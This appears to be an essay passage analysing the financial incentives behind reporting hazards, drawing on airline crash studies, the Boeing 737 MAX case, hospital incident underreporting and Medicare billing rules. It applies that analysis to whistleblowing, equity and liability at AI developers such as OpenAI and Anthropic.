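### Crashes that cost more than the average

Investors distinguish between crashes that are the airline's fault and those that are not. In *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, Mitchell and Maloney (1989) found that airlines at fault lost a statistically significant amount of value, while the others did not. A motive to prevent crashes depends on this difference, because it means an airline can avoid the loss by avoiding the error.

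A company that expects to pay for crashes that are its fault has a reason to fix hazards, but less reason to report them. Evidence of fault often consists of earlier warnings, and after a crash, a written report of a hazard can prove that the airline knew about it. The company therefore also has a reason to keep hazards out of its files.

Ho and colleagues (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that the airline's shares fell further as fatalities rose. Estimates of the average fall vary. Among the studies that Akyildirim and colleagues review, one estimates a drop of about 1.5% within a day of the crash, and another, covering 138 disasters between 1962 and 2003, estimates 2.8%.

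An average can also hide the few cases that managers have most reason to fear. Malaysia Airlines was already unprofitable when it lost two airliners within five months in 2014, and the government then nationalised it. In 1996, a crash in Florida killed 110 people aboard a plane operated by the American carrier ValuJet. Passengers' fears mattered in both cases, but ValuJet also lost all its revenue for more than three months because the FAA shut it down. Within two years, ValuJet had merged with a smaller company and dropped its own name.

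Some economists doubt that even large falls in share price make airlines safer. Scheraga and Ornstein (1991), in *Market forces and airline safety*, found that share prices moved sharply after accidents but attributed this to investors trading airline shares for the short term. They concluded that the losses give no direct motive to improve safety. A manager who expects the price to recover in a week has little reason to change crew training.

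Fines add very little to what a crash costs an airline. *Public and Private Safety Enforcement in the Air Transportation Industry* (Funari, 2011) found that the FAA's penalties against passenger airlines averaged about $25,000 from 1990 to 2006. An airline's share price did not change significantly when the FAA announced a fine, even one over $1 million. Lawsuits looked more effective at improving safety. For an average airline, ten more lawsuits in a quarter were followed by between 0.5 and 1 fewer injuries. But lawsuits cluster after bad accidents, and a bad quarter is usually followed by a better one whatever the airline does, so some of this association may be chance. If lawsuits do make airlines safer, they also make it riskier to put an error on record.

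### Manufacturers and engine makers

Aircraft makers seem to lose more in dollars than airlines do, at least when their aircraft may be at fault. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, estimated that makers lost an average of $21.3 million after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structural integrity. He tried to separate the cost of regulation and lawsuits from that of lost business, and concluded that regulation and lawsuits could not explain the whole loss. Such crashes are rare, so one expensive crash could account for much of the average. An obvious candidate is the 1979 DC-10 crash at Chicago, after which the FAA grounded the model for five weeks.

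The study of 138 disasters seems to show the opposite, because manufacturers' shares fell by only 0.8% in a day and airlines' by 2.8%. This is partly because manufacturers are usually much bigger companies. A 0.8% fall takes $160 million off the value of a $20 billion manufacturer, whereas a 2.8% fall takes $56 million off the value of a $2 billion airline. The study also included crashes in which nobody suspected the aircraft.

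Engine makers apparently lose money after a crash, whatever its cause. In *The Influence of Aviation Disasters on Engine Manufacturers*, Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues (2021) found that shares in the company that made the engines fell by an average of 1.64% in one day. Over the next six months, those shares did more than 6.5% worse than the market, and the companies' net income also fell.

These losses are suspiciously large. The sample includes conglomerates such as General Electric, which was worth roughly $250 billion in the mid-2010s and also made power turbines and medical scanners. A 1.64% fall would have cost its shareholders about $4 billion, almost twice the value of the lives lost in a crash that kills 150 people. Over six months, many other things, such as oil prices or a weak power business, could move such a company's shares.

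If engine makers lose money after a crash even when their engines worked perfectly, they can't protect themselves just by making better engines. So they have some reason to want every airline that uses their engines to hear about hazards of all kinds, including those unrelated to engines.

### When a rival crashes

A crash may send passengers to competing airlines, or it may frighten people off flying and bring stricter rules and higher insurance premiums for all airlines. An airline has some financial reason to share what it knows about preventing a rival's crash if it would lose money from the crash, but none if it would gain.

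In *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998) used the share prices of airlines that had not crashed to test whether passengers switch airlines after a crash and whether they become more afraid of flying in general. They measured how much each airline's markets overlapped with those of the airline that crashed. If passengers switch, the airlines with the most overlap should do best. A general fear of flying should lower the shares even of an airline with no overlap. They found evidence of both effects, so the same crash could benefit a direct competitor and hurt an airline that served different markets.

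Other researchers disagree about each half of this result. Chance and Ferris (1987) found that the loss was confined to the airline that crashed. *Mutual forbearance, the representativeness heuristic and airline safety*, which uses data on fares and passengers from 1984 to 1997, detected no switching between large carriers after one of them crashed, though small carriers lost passengers. Investors may have expected switching that never happened, since share prices reflect their expectations rather than what passengers did. Ho and colleagues found that rivals' shares rose after crashes with few deaths and fell after large disasters.

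The last finding matters most for reporting because it suggests that airlines share a financial interest in preventing the worst accidents, but not necessarily the smaller ones.

Even when a competitor's crash would lose an airline business, the airline has only a weak financial interest in preventing it. Suppose the airline finds a hazard that also threatens a competitor, and a warning would lower the chance of a crash there by 1 in 1,000. If the crash would cost the airline $5 million in lost business, the warning is worth $5,000 to it. If the crash would instead bring it $5 million in new business, the warning costs it $5,000. A single bad headline about the airline's own near miss could easily cost more than $5,000. Whether the crash would hurt or help the airline can therefore determine whether it gives the warning only after someone has made disclosure almost free.

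American airlines have come close to this through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which companies, unions and government agencies formed in 1997, the year after ValuJet's crash and the loss of TWA Flight 800. Higgins writes in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that CAST's members decided early on that airlines would not compete on safety and would share their safety data. Airlines now pool their data through an FAA programme that shares its findings without identifying the airline, which removes most of the risk of a bad headline.

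The airlines also gave up little by promising not to compete on safety. Savage observes that they rarely mention their safety records in advertisements, because passengers can't tell whether one airline is safer than another and so won't pay extra for a safer one. But the promise may matter to an airline that discloses a problem, since no competitor will use the disclosure to win its customers.

Fear of one another's crashes may not be the only reason the airlines came together. The FAA belongs to CAST and regulates most of the other members, who may have found it unwise to stay away. Airbus and Boeing are also both members, although Airbus gains when Boeing is in trouble. *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) covers eight nonfatal incidents involving Boeing aircraft in the first half of 2024. Boeing's shares fell around the dates of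 the incidents, and the shares of Airbus and Embraer, a smaller competitor, rose.

Share prices did not change significantly for airlines as a group, but they fell for airlines with many Boeing aircraft, low-cost carriers and airlines with poor safety records. These companies had a financial reason to want Boeing's faults disclosed before they took delivery, while Airbus had no financial reason to help Boeing find them. Higgins proposes a body like CAST for AI developers. Their willingness to share information would depend partly on whether they lose or gain customers when a competitor's system fails.

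### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Engineers who did not have to fly on the 737 MAX for a living had designed its MCAS software, which pushed the nose down repeatedly in both crashes because of a false reading from a single sensor.

Some Boeing staff did imagine themselves in the passengers' place. In February 2018, an employee asked a colleague in a message whether they would put their family on a MAX flown by pilots trained on its simulator. Both said they would not. The messages, which Boeing released two years later, were about faults in the simulators, not MCAS, but both employees plainly thought something was unsafe.

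Four months later Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737, wrote to the head of the programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes. He too said he hesitated to put his family on a Boeing aircraft, and he recommended stopping production for a time. The head of the programme did not act on the report, and Boeing kept the line running. Pierson reported his worry, while the employees in the messages apparently shared theirs only with each other, so the thought of a relative on board can't by itself explain who spoke up.

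Boeing had commercial reasons to keep the differences between the MAX and the older 737 small. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. Anyone at Boeing who drew the regulator's attention to unfamiliar software risked costing the company that discount on every MAX it sold to Southwest, one of its largest customers, so R in the inequality was not zero.

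Boeing also waited until after the first crash to tell the airlines and the FAA about a smaller fault. By its own account, its engineers discovered in 2017 that a light meant to warn when two sensors gave different readings did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing reviewed the fault internally, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in a later software update.

Eight days after that crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that reminded crews of an existing emergency procedure but did not name MCAS. It described MCAS to them a few days later. Pilots were angry that nobody had told them about the software, and some complained to NASA's ASRS that the manual was inadequate. Their complaints are some of the better evidence for shared fate in this episode, because the people who had to fly the aircraft asked for information its maker had left out. They also risked much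 less by complaining to NASA than a Boeing engineer would have by complaining to the FAA.

Investors gave Boeing little reason to hurry. Its shares fell after the first crash, recovered, and reached a record high at the beginning of March 2019, days before the second crash. In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the software. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction.

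After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the US grounding lasted 20 months. By January 2020, Boeing expected the grounding to cost it more than $18 billion. At the current official value of a life, the deaths amounted to a loss of about $4.9 billion. Even allowing for the airlines' losses, some of which Boeing compensated, Boeing bore a very large share of the harm. The $21.3 million figure in Chalk's study cannot be applied to a case like this.

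Boeing's share of the loss was eventually large, but a decision to report depends on what the decision-maker expects at the time. The company's record share price suggests that investors did not generally expect an $18 billion loss. Most of the loss came from the grounding, which regulators ordered only after a second aircraft had crashed.

### Boeing's reporting channel after the losses

Boeing still had problems with its reporting system in 2024 despite its financial losses, which suggests that such losses are not enough to make a company want reports. In February of that year, a panel of experts convened by the FAA on Congress's orders published its review of the company's safety culture. The panel found a gap between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees believed. Staff were confused about which reporting system to use. Boeing had made retaliation harder by reorganising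 the management of employees who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf, but the panel thought that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs.

These findings came almost five years after the grounding began. Boeing had lost billions of dollars, but an engineer who reported a problem still risked losing a pay rise or a job, and would receive almost none of the money saved by preventing another crash.

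Reports did increase in 2024. On 5 January, a panel covering an unused door blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because the factory had left out the bolts that held it. Nobody died. Boeing later said submissions to its internal channel, Speak Up, rose by more than 500% in the first two months of the year from the same months of 2023.

The staff's physical exposure to the aircraft had not changed, so it can't explain the rise. But many other things had changed at once. Managers were urging people to use the channel, the news was full of Boeing's defects, and workers may have feared for their jobs if another aircraft failed. Boeing published a percentage increase but not the number of hazards it corrected. The figure therefore shows that employees became more willing to file reports or had more to report, but it shows little about whether the reports made aircraft safer.

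### Paying for the crash and paying for the disclosure

Boeing's shares fell by about 8% on the first trading day after the door panel blew out, cutting the company's value by roughly $12 billion. A loss like that gives a manufacturer a strong reason to check its bolts. The manufacturer may also conclude that investors will react badly to news of any defect, including one that an inspector finds in the factory and nobody outside knows about.

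Suppose a company can remove a hazard that has a 1% chance of causing a crash. The repair is worth $45,000 to an airline that expects to lose $4.5 million from a crash, and $180 million to a manufacturer that expects to lose $18 billion. The financial motive to prevent a crash can therefore range from weak to very strong, depending largely on whether managers expect customers to notice and regulators to ground the aircraft.

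Disclosure is worth much less to a manufacturer that can repair the fault silently, like the AI firm in the earlier example. If telling airlines and the regulator would remove only the last tenth of the risk, disclosure is worth $18 million, while news a tenth as damaging as that of the door panel would cost shareholders $1.2 billion. Disclosure would pay only if telling outsiders lowered the chance of an $18 billion crash by almost seven percentage points. It can lower the chance that much when pilots need the information to survive the fault, as they did with MCAS, but a company that expects its own repair to arrive in time can easily persuade itself that disclosure would make less difference.

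A company has more reason to disclose a fault if it expects someone to expose it anyway and expects to pay more for having hidden it. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but most of that money was compensation to airlines and victims' families. The criminal fine was $244 million, a little over 1% of what Boeing expected the grounding to cost.

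## Reporting in medicine, where staff do not share the patient's risk

American hospitals took up incident reporting widely after 1999, when the US Institute of Medicine recommended it in *To Err Is Human*. They borrowed the idea from aviation and other dangerous industries. Hospitals could copy the forms and databases, but a surgeon who injures a patient is not physically hurt, so the staff's share of bodily harm in the inequality is close to zero. If shared fate explains aviation's candour, hospital staff should report only a small part of the harm they see. They do, but physical risk does little to explain who reports and what they leave out.

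### How much harm goes unreported

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), measured underreporting of harm to patients. Reviewers examined the records of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Physicians identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The investigators then asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems contained these events.

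Hospitals responded about 293 events, and staff had reported 40 of them, or 14%. The rate was no better for the most serious harm, as staff had reported two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The other 16 included four deaths from bleeding after patients received blood thinners.

Every hospital that answered had a reporting system. Administrators thought that staff probably hadn't considered 62% of all the events reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious error or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were events that staff usually reported but hadn't this time. The administrators were guessing at other people's reasons two years later, and they may have found it easier to say that staff misunderstood the rules than that they were afraid.

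Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. Neither kind of event endangered the staff, so risk to themselves doesn't explain the difference. Hospitals often train people to report falls. A fall also happens at a definite moment, while an infection develops over days and can look like bad luck.

The 14% figure includes harm that nobody could have prevented and harm that appeared only after the patient had gone home. ASRS has no similar estimate of unreported events, so the figure can't show that hospital staff report a smaller share of what goes wrong than pilots do.

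The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that reviewers found 299 harm events among 770 patients, and that 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of those events. Of the 266, the hospitals had captured 94, or 35%, and missed 49%. The investigators couldn't tell whether the other 16% had been captured.

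Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) treats the fall in the share of harm events missed, from 86% to 49%, as progress. Hospitals may well have become better at detecting harm, but their staff had not necessarily become more candid. The first study counted only events that reached an incident reporting system. The second also counted harm that hospitals found by two methods that do not require anyone to volunteer a report. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%.

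Reports often changed little. In the first study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events and changed a policy or practice after five. In the second, they investigated 17 of the 48 captured events for which the inspector general had enough information, and made improvements after 11. Mark Graban, who writes Lean Blog, concludes that staff stay silent because they think reporting is futile, not because they are afraid. But hospitals gave these answers to a federal inspector, and they had little reason to say that their staff feared punishment.

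### Why nurses report more than physicians

Nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports in the 2012 study. Hospitals employ more nurses than physicians, so we would expect nurses to file most of the reports. But *Understanding nurses' and physicians' fear of repercussions for reporting errors* (Castel, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2015) cites research in which nurses also report at far higher rates than physicians. Shared fate can't explain this difference in rates, because neither group shares the patient's risk.

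*Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* (Anderson, Stephens and colleagues, 2024) surveyed general surgeons and urologists at the University of Kentucky, and 39 of 116 replied. Seven of 24 attending physicians, who are fully trained, and 6 of 13 residents, who are still in training, had filed a report in the past year. People who answer a survey about reporting are probably more interested in it than those who don't, so the rates among all 116 may be lower.

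Two-thirds of each group felt that filing a report meant writing up the person instead of the problem, and about as many complained of poor feedback. Sixteen of the 24 attending physicians thought that senior people were open to staff's safety concerns, but only 3 of the 15 residents did. Yet the residents were, if anything, more likely to have filed a report. With so few people, that difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that fear of senior people is the main obstacle to reporting.

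Nurses and physicians also fear different things. According to the research that Castel and colleagues review, physicians worry about blame, lawsuits, bad publicity and losing the goodwill of colleagues, while nurses worry about discipline and promotion. Castel and colleagues analysed answers from 2,319 nurses and 386 physicians in three Canadian provinces. Age, sex and length of service explained almost none of the variation in fear. How seriously staff thought their managers took safety explained about 16% of it among nurses and 28% among physicians.

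This suggests that managers can lower S, the expected harm from disclosure. But the same people rated both their managers and their own fear on one questionnaire, and people who are already afraid may rate their managers lower. The researchers also measured fear, not the number of reports.

Nurses have plenty to fear and still report more, so something other than fear probably explains the gap. One cause is that hospitals treat reporting as the nurses' job. Dlaba, Scheepers and colleagues (2026), in *Policy implementers' perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, held focus groups with 123 staff at three public hospitals in South Africa. Doctors at two of the hospitals said they filed a report only when a senior doctor told them to. Physiotherapists and occupational therapists usually waited for a nurse to do it, and the hospitals aimed most of their training at nurses.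 Junior nursing staff could not fill in the form, although they might be the first to see a patient fall. One manager explained that this was because the report had to be comprehensive and could end up in court.

American nurses also find some harm through routine checks. In the 2012 study, scheduled assessments, such as inspecting a patient's skin for pressure ulcers, revealed 16 of the 40 reported events. A nurse who already has to record the state of a patient's skin needs less motive to report an ulcer.

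Feedback can increase physicians' reporting too. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment by Ngo and colleagues in which a physician answered every report from another physician within a week, explaining what the hospital had done about it. The share of reports that came from physicians doubled, although their own safety had not changed. That share may have started very low. In the inequality, feedback raises d, or at least the reporter's estimate of it.

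### Levy's objection

Paul Levy, a former chief executive of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and Terry Fairbanks, a specialist in how people interact with equipment and procedures, think aviation is safer than medicine because it has a stronger safety culture and rules that allow for the ways people make mistakes. In *Many hospitals approach safety improvement the wrong way* (2013), Levy rejects the explanation that doctors, unlike pilots, don't share the risk. He quotes Fairbanks as saying that no pilot follows the rules because he expects to crash otherwise, and adds that no doctor ignores them out of indifference to the patient.

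Fairbanks's best argument starts from his claim that most medical errors are slips, which happen during tasks that experts perform automatically, without thinking about them. A surgeon who isn't thinking about the task isn't thinking about its dangers either, so putting the surgeon at risk would not prevent the slip. Punishing slips would only discourage staff from reporting them.

This argument is good on the motive to prevent harm, but it doesn't apply to the motive to report. Filling in a form is deliberate, and the person has time to consider the personal consequences. Levy doesn't compare reporting rates, and in an earlier post on his blog, Not Running a Hospital, he describes his position as something he wants to believe.

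The hospital data partly support him. Reporting differs greatly between falls and infections, between nurses and physicians, and between physicians with and without feedback. None of the staff share the patient's danger, so other causes must be strong. But because s is close to zero in every case, the comparisons can't show what would happen to reporting if s rose.

Injuries to staff are a closer test of whether personal risk motivates reporting. In 2007 Makary and colleagues published a survey of 699 surgeons in training at 17 American medical centres about accidental needle injuries, which can give a surgeon HIV or hepatitis. The surgeons had not reported 51% of their most recent injuries to the hospital's health service for employees, and the most common reason was lack of time. When the patient was at high risk of carrying such an infection, they left 16% unreported.

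People can neglect to report even their own injuries, but serious personal danger does seem to make them report more. This is better evidence that shared fate motivates reporting than anything in the comparison between pilots and mechanics. But the case is unusually favourable, because a surgeon who reports promptly can get treatment that may prevent infection, while a pilot who reports an ambiguous clearance gets much less protection.

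Levy could also be right about doctors' motives if medicine simply learns less from its failures. In *On error management*, Helmreich (2000) points out that air accidents are highly visible and often kill many people, so they lead to exhaustive investigations and public reports. Medical errors harm patients one at a time and seldom make national news. This difference helps explain why aviation built better systems for learning from accidents, but not why a pilot would report a near miss that nobody else noticed.

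### Conscience as a motive

Some hospital staff report incidents even when nobody would know if they kept quiet. A physiotherapist in the South African study said they would report an unseen incident because they could not sleep otherwise, and Dlaba and colleagues found that personal values were the main motive people gave for reporting. This agrees with the earlier calculation for pilots, in which even slight concern for other people outweighed the reporter's own stake.

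But concern for patients gives staff a reason to report only if a report might help patients. One doctor said he had filled in hundreds of forms and was still reporting the same incidents three years later. He may have cared as much as ever, but he had stopped believing that d was above zero. Someone who reports to sleep at night is less affected, because filing brings relief even if nobody reads the form. That relief belongs in I, the private benefit of filing.

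Fear can also keep staff from acting on their conscience. Nurses in the same focus groups described formal warnings after patients developed pressure ulcers, and one feared that reporting would lead to a disciplinary hearing and the loss of her job. People are also more likely to claim a conscience in front of colleagues than to admit they lack one. The American figures suggest a further limit on conscience as a motive. If administrators were right about why staff missed most events, the staff didn't recognise them as reportable harm, so they had no reason to feel guilty about not reporting them.

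In England, disclosure is no longer left to conscience alone. Quick (2022), in *Duties of Candour in Healthcare*, describes the death of ten-year-old Robbie Powell in 1990 and the later evidence that two family doctors had forged a referral letter and altered his notes. In response, the doctors' regulator required doctors to explain serious harm to patients or their parents, and since 2014 the law has required similar openness from healthcare organisations. Quick lists fear of litigation among the reasons clinicians stay silent. He also cites American programmes that combine disclosure with early offers of compensation and have not had higher liability costs, so some clinicians may overestimate the financial risk of disclosure.

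### What a hospital earns from complications

A hospital may gain financially when a patient gets an infection, though a salaried nurse does not. Eappen and colleagues (2013) studied 34,256 surgical patients discharged in 2010 from a non-profit group of 12 hospitals in the southern United States. About 5% had at least one of ten severe complications that hospitals can often prevent, such as pneumonia or an infected wound. The researchers calculated each patient's contribution margin, which is what the hospital received minus the costs that varied with that patient's care. This margin goes towards fixed costs such as buildings and equipment.

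| Insurer | Margin without complications | Margin with complications | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurer | $16,936 | $55,953 | +$39,017 |
| Medicare | $1,880 | $3,629 | +$1,749 |

Complications reduced the margin for patients who paid for themselves and patients on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. A hospital's financial interest in preventing an infection therefore depended on who was paying. Preventing 50 of these complications among privately insured patients would have reduced the hospitals' margin by almost $2 million. R in the inequality was positive, as it may be for the developer of an engagement-driven product.

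The study doesn't show that complications caused all of the extra margin, since patients who develop them are often sicker to begin with and have bigger operations. It also doesn't show that any manager tolerated complications for the money.

Whether a hospital loses money by preventing complications also depends on whether it can fill its beds. Patients with complications stayed about four times as long. In that time, the same bed could have held four privately insured patients without complications, who would have brought in about $68,000 instead of the $56,000 from one patient with complications. A full hospital with a waiting list could earn more by preventing complications, while a hospital with empty beds would earn less.

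### When Medicare stopped paying

Medicare pays hospitals a fixed price for each stay, based on the patient's diagnoses, and a complication can move the patient into a higher-priced category. Since 1 October 2008, Medicare has refused to pay the higher price for certain complications that begin in hospital, including some infections, severe pressure ulcers and injuries from falls. The hospital must state on its bill whether the patient already had each condition on arrival.

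Researchers disagree about whether the rule reduced harm. In 2012 Lee and colleagues studied infections at 398 hospitals or hospital systems, using counts by infection-control staff instead of billing records. Bloodstream infections from catheters had been falling by 4.8% a quarter before the rule and fell by 4.7% a quarter afterwards. Urinary infections from catheters did not fall any faster either. In 2015 Waters and colleagues, using a different database of 1,381 hospitals, found that the trend in both infections improved by about a tenth, but found no significant change for pressure ulcers or injuries from falls. On this evidence, the rule prevented a modest number of infections at best.

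The bills changed more abruptly. Kawai and colleagues, also in 2015, studied Medicare bills from 569 hospitals in three states. When the rule took effect, the odds that a bill listed an infection from a catheter dropped at once, by about 25% for bloodstream infections and by 13% for urinary infections. Lee and colleagues, who studied a different set of hospitals, found no such sudden improvement in patients, so much of the drop was probably a change in what hospitals wrote on their bills.

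The rule also took away very little money. Meddings and colleagues found that in 2009 it lowered the payment for only 25 of 781,343 hospital stays in Michigan. Hospitals there billed for many urinary infections but rarely recorded that a catheter was responsible. This can happen without fraud, because billing staff work from the physician's notes, which may not mention the catheter. But a hospital that loses money by recording the catheter has little reason to ask physicians for better notes.

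The rule affects prevention and recording differently. Suppose an infection costs a hospital $8,000 to treat and would raise Medicare's payment by $10,000.

| Situation | Extra payment | Extra cost | Effect on the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | $10,000 | $8,000 | +$2,000 |
| After the rule, recorded as starting in hospital | 0 | $8,000 | −$8,000 |
| After the rule, recorded as present on arrival | $10,000 | $8,000 | +$2,000 |
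| No infection | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the rule, the hospital made $2,000 from the infection and had no financial reason to conceal where it began. Now an honest hospital saves $8,000 by preventing the infection. But once the infection has happened, the hospital gains $10,000 by falsely reporting that the patient arrived with it, and so makes as much money as before the rule. Taking away the profit from harm gives the hospital a reason both to prevent the harm and to hide it. If hiding it is easy, the hospital no longer has a financial reason to prevent it.

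This applies mainly to the hospital and the people who prepare its bills. The patients in the 2012 study left hospital in the first month of the rule, and staff had reported one of the eight events in the sample that were on Medicare's list. That rate is about the same as the 14% for all harm, so there is no sign that nurses were concealing those events in particular, though eight events are too few to be sure. One incident form that the inspector general reproduced does include the question "Was the bill adjusted?" A member of staff filed it five minutes after a patient fell, on the day the rule took effect.

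Hospitals are less forthcoming when a report goes outside the hospital. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, a companion to the 2025 study, found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had captured, and they reported five. Hospitals had already detected these events, so they didn't fail to report them because they were unaware of the harm, though some may not have known that the rules applied.

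A payer can weaken the motive to hide harm if it has another way to find it. The inspector general's reviewers read patients' records instead of relying on the hospital's own reports. Reading every record would be expensive, but Medicare could check a random sample of bills. If it checked one in ten, a hospital that made a false entry would keep the $10,000 in the example nine times out of ten, so the fine would have to exceed $90,000 for false entries to lose money on average. Even then, the reviewers could find only what physicians had written down.

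## Who bears the loss when an AI system causes harm

Medicare pays hospitals for treatment, so it can change how much an infection costs them. AI developers have no comparable payer. When an AI system hurts someone, the victim bears the loss unless a court, customers or investors shift some of it to the developer, and very little of that reaches the engineer who could have reported the fault. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be an exception, because the developers would die too.

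### Staff who use their own products

Staff at AI developers use the same systems as the public, so a fault can hurt them too, but they are a tiny fraction of users. Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. If a fault is equally likely to hurt any of them, one OpenAI engineer's expected share of the bodily harm is 1/1,200,000,000, compared with 1/150 for the pilot in the earlier example. Her real share is probably even smaller, because she knows how the model fails and is less likely to trust it in a crisis. AI can also harm people who have never used it, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

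Developers come closest to the shared fate of a pilot and passengers when they use their models to build new ones. In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement that American companies file before they sell shares to the public. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warns that models could pass flaws on to their successors, where they would be hard to detect. Its staff therefore have a practical reason to tell colleagues about odd model behaviour, but much less reason to tell outsiders, because their colleagues are the people who can fix it.

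### OpenAI's exit agreements

Staff share more of their employer's fortunes through the equity that makes up much of their pay. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars.

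Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. In a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said that the provision should never have been in the documents and that he had not known about it. Piper then published leaked company papers. Business Insider describes some of them, the April 2023 incorporation documents for the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Altman had signed these documents, and Piper found passages in them that gave the company almost arbitrary power over that equity.

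A signature doesn't prove that he had read those passages, but it hardly mattered to the people leaving whether he had. They had to decide what to say based on what OpenAI could do to them, and a company's power to take away millions of dollars can keep people quiet even if the company never uses it.

Leaving a company normally makes it safer to talk about its faults, because it can no longer fire you. The exit agreement replaced that risk with a larger one, the loss of vested equity. The engineer in the earlier example valued the good her report would do at about $10,000. If she had left with $5 million in vested equity, a one-in-500 chance of losing it would have been enough to offset that value.

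Some people refused to sign anyway, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. He expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's net worth by refusing. That equity gave him a strong reason to stay silent, so conscience is the more likely explanation for his refusal.

OpenAI told Piper that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity and that it was releasing former staff from their promises not to criticise it. It published its policy on how staff can raise concerns in October 2024 and announced a revised version in January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* finds that the policy offers few specific protections and points out that concerns go through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company against them. The change protected vested equity more than future earnings, because most staff have contracts that let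 OpenAI dismiss them at any time, and dismissal could still cost them large future payouts.

The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) asked AI developers whether their whistleblowing policies were public. OpenAI supplied a link, while xAI and Anthropic answered that they had policies but kept them private.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how willing staff at AI companies are to speak up. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at these companies, has invited staff at six large developers to take an anonymous survey about it. AIWI promises not to rank the companies, so that staff have no reason to make their employer look better or worse than it is. But people who distrust their employer may be especially keen to answer, and the most frightened may not answer at all.

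### When equity makes silence pay

Equity can discourage reports even if the employer never threatens to take it away. Suppose an employee holds shares worth $10 million, and a serious failure would cut their value by a fifth. A public report that lowers the chance of that failure by one percentage point is worth $20,000 to her as a shareholder. If the report also lowers the share price by 1%, she loses $100,000. She gains only if the report lowers the chance of failure by more than five percentage points.

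When an employee can sell her shares also matters. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days to sell, though staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. An employee who plans to sell the rest after the 180 days would bear the full loss from bad news now, and none of the loss from a failure next year. The seven founders have to wait up to a year, so they have somewhat more reason to worry about next year's failures.

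Some Anthropic staff have pledged equity to charity. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi's close reading of the filing, describes a special class of voting shares that staff receive almost entirely in proportion to these pledges. Staff don't personally lose money when the shares they have pledged fall in price, but they may mind the loss just as much because they care about the causes that would receive them.

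These calculations apply to reports that reach the public. A report to a manager or an internal safety team doesn't affect the share price, so owning shares gives staff some reason to report problems internally.

### Harm that no developer could pay for

A firm can't lose more than it has. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that a firm that is liable for all the harm it causes, but couldn't pay for all of it, takes too little care and does too much of the risky activity. It also has less reason to buy insurance, because the premium would cover losses it could otherwise escape through bankruptcy. A negligence rule can work better, because a firm owes nothing if it took reasonable care. Even a firm that couldn't pay the full damages may then prefer to be careful.

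If the firm is worth W and the total harm is H, its owners lose at most the smaller of the two. When H is larger than W, the firm bears at most W/H of the harm.

At the price of its share offering, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, counting only the shares already issued. If courts required it to, it could pay in full for a $1 billion harm, or even a $1 trillion one. A disaster that killed a million people would do $14.2 trillion of harm at the official US value of a life, and the firm could pay at most 8% of that. Shareholders lose no more money once the harm exceeds $1.1 trillion, so a report that would reduce a $14 trillion disaster to $2 trillion would save them nothing.

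After a disaster, victims would collect much less than shareholders lost. Most of a developer's market value reflects expected future profits, which a disaster could erase in a day. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal, and commitments to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on computing. In a bankruptcy, its suppliers would compete with the victims for whatever was left.

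Gabriel Weil applies the same reasoning to AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that ordinary damages can't deter the worst outcomes, because no developer or insurer could pay them and there might be no working courts to award them.

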